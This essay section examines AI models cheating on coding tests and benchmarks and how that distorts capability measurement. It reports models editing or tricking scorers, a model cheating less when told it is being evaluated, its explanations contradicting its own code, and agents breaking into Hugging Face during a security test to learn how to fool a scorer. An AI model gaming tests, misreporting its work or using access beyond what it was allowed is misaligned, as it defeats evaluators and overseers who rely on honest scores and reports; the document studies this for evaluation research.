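The cheating rate for Claude Opus 5.5 ranges from about 4 to 30 percent, depending on who designed the tests. Both organisations found far less cheating by Claude than by Grok or Gemini, so their rankings agree better than their rates. Gray Swan's lowest rate was 0.8 percent, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, but a rate that low in 25 scenarios doesn't rule out kinds of cheating that nobody tested. *CheatBench* notes this limit in its own results, which show only whether an agent took the opportunities to cheat that the test's designers had planted.

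### Three estimates for one model

Cheating also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up.

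| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | — |

How evaluators count cheating can change a model's estimated time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 57 percent if those runs are left out, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. The first figure puts the time horizon below 16 hours and the other two put it above.

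Once the estimate exceeds the length of the longest tasks, little evidence limits it. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set that METR (2026) introduced in January take a person eight hours or more. When METR left out the cheating runs, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This is reasonable for measuring how often a model does the job as asked, but it can understate ability, because a model that cheated might have solved the problem honestly if the shortcut had been closed. Undetected cheating can also make scores overstate ability. In the *ImpossibleBench* experiments, language models that checked for cheating caught 86 to 89 percent of it on short problems but only 42 to 65 percent on problems from large projects.

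Leaving out the runs in which the model cheated gives a fair score only if it would otherwise have done about as well on them as on the rest. If models mostly cheat when they are stuck, this removes runs that would have failed and raises the score, much as a school's average rises when its weakest students stay at home.

METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other test results that OpenAI shared, and from the general trend in AI, that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models. This seems sensible, but it relies on evidence from outside METR's own test, some of it from the company that made the model. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

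### A benchmark that failed without an exploit

A test can also stop being useful without any model breaking the rules. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that companies have used since 2024 to compare coding models. A model receives the problem description and existing code but can't see the tests. OpenAI, which created this version, audited it and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two faults.

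Some tests rejected correct answers. One, for example, required a function name that wasn't in the problem's description, so a working solution that used another name failed. OpenAI examined 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 problems. These make up 16 percent of the full set, so a model that solved every other problem would score about 84 percent. The best published score was already 80.9 percent.

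The models had also seen some of the answers. The problems come from public code, which many companies use for training. All the leading models that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the description for at least some problems. This knowledge helped them pass the flawed tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning mentioned a setting that the test required but the description did not mention. If memory explained all 31, it would have added 6.2 points to the model's score, slightly more than the 6 points by which the best score by any model had risen in the previous six months.

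The overly strict tests were a bad measure from the start, though they mattered less while models failed most of the problems. The effect of seeing answers in training is closer to the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Someone who chooses the highest-scoring model will tend to choose one that has seen more of the answers, even if no company trained its model to do well on this test. Watching the models for cheating wouldn't reveal the problem, because each model simply wrote code and submitted it.

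A new set of problems can help with memorised answers, but its tests may also be flawed. OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and the best score on its public problems rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30 percent of the problems were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. If that estimate is right, solving every sound problem would give a score of only about 70 percent, so the best model must have gained about 10 points or more from broken ones. Some tests accepted incomplete solutions.

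### Is a trained model an adversary?

Gao and colleagues did not expect their 2022 experiments to show the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, because they thought the models were too weak for it. They warned that their curves for predicting the effects of optimisation might become inaccurate once models were capable enough.

Whether AI systems have shown the adversarial form of Goodhart's law depends partly on the definition. Gao and colleagues say it occurs when a model "actively manipulates the proxy", and a coding model that changes its scoring program clearly does that. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition requires an agent with aims of its own, which is harder to establish.

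On a strict reading, the boat program was not an adversary, because it had no information that its makers wanted it to finish a race. Training tried many ways of steering and strengthened those that scored well. METR points out that this reasoning no longer applies to modern language models. After o3 had produced a plan to cheat on one task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

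But o3 could know that a plan was unwanted without having a goal that the plan served, just as people can accurately describe bad habits they still have. Gui (2026) argues in *Coding or Cheating?* that cheating by coding models is this kind of habit, a "learned shortcut". Gui gave models 20 hard problems from three large software projects after removing everything that would let them recover the answers. Nearly every model still searched for the answers, usually after it had tried to solve the problem honestly and got stuck. Gui attributes this to training in environments where such searches had worked.

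The fruitless searching looks like a habit, but an agent pursuing a high score would also search if it had no sign that the answers were gone. Gui did not examine how the models were trained, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

On a broader reading, the training process can count as the adversary, whether or not the model has aims. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, including behavior that exploits errors in the scorer. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a small language model on yes-or-no legal questions but rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length. Its accuracy fell from 50 to 7 percent, mainly because it stopped giving an answer in the required form. The model may have learned to avoid giving a definite answer, or its answers may have grown so long that the length limit cut off the last line. In either case, it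 gained reward while getting worse at the task, which doesn't require any intent to deceive.

This reading has a practical advantage, since a person who relies on the score faces much the same danger whether a model or its training found the flaw. But it makes the adversarial form too broad. It would include the boat, as well as a model that learned to write overlong answers, which Gao and colleagues treat as the extremal form. It also leaves out a difference that matters for fixing the scorer. Closing the flaw may be enough if cheating is a fixed habit, but a model that pursues the score may look for another flaw during the same task, without further training.

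The most useful evidence would therefore come from changing the situation after training. A model that pursues a high score should stop cheating when cheating no longer helps it get one. BlueDot Impact published a small replication of METR's work that found some sign of this. In ten runs on one task, o3 cheated every time, and clearer instructions didn't help. With a warning in the prompt that cheating would lead to disqualification, o3 cheated in three runs out of ten.

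In peralice's experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs on one task, but in only 7 percent when told in the prompt that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The newer model may avoid cheating when it expects someone to notice, or it may have learned in training to respond to such wording without weighing the consequences. Both experiments are small, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

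Agents can also do far more than repeat a shortcut they have practised. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises the inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the break-in was to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick it.

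A better experiment would train two copies of the same model, one on tasks with flawed scorers and the other on the same tasks with the flaws repaired. It would then test both with a new scorer that has a different kind of flaw. If only the first copy cheated, and only in ways it had practised, that would support Gui's explanation. If the first copy found the new flaw but did not exploit it when told that nobody would use the score, it would be behaving much more like an agent with an aim. If the second copy cheated, that would show that flawed scorers in this stage of training were not the only cause.

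For now, the coding models meet Gao and colleagues' definition, while the evidence that they have aims of their own is suggestive at best. That evidence is still enough reason not to assume that closing one gap will end the cheating. METR also advises developers to repair a scorer when they find a flaw, instead of just penalising the model, because penalties can teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

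A drop in visible cheating would be hard to interpret. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI could also detect worse problems. METR said that a large drop in such misbehaviour in future models might be more worrying. When peralice reviewed the runs that an automatic grader had flagged as cheating by Fable 5.2, the model's explanations made the grader look mistaken, but a closer check showed that the numbers in those explanations differed from the ones in its code.
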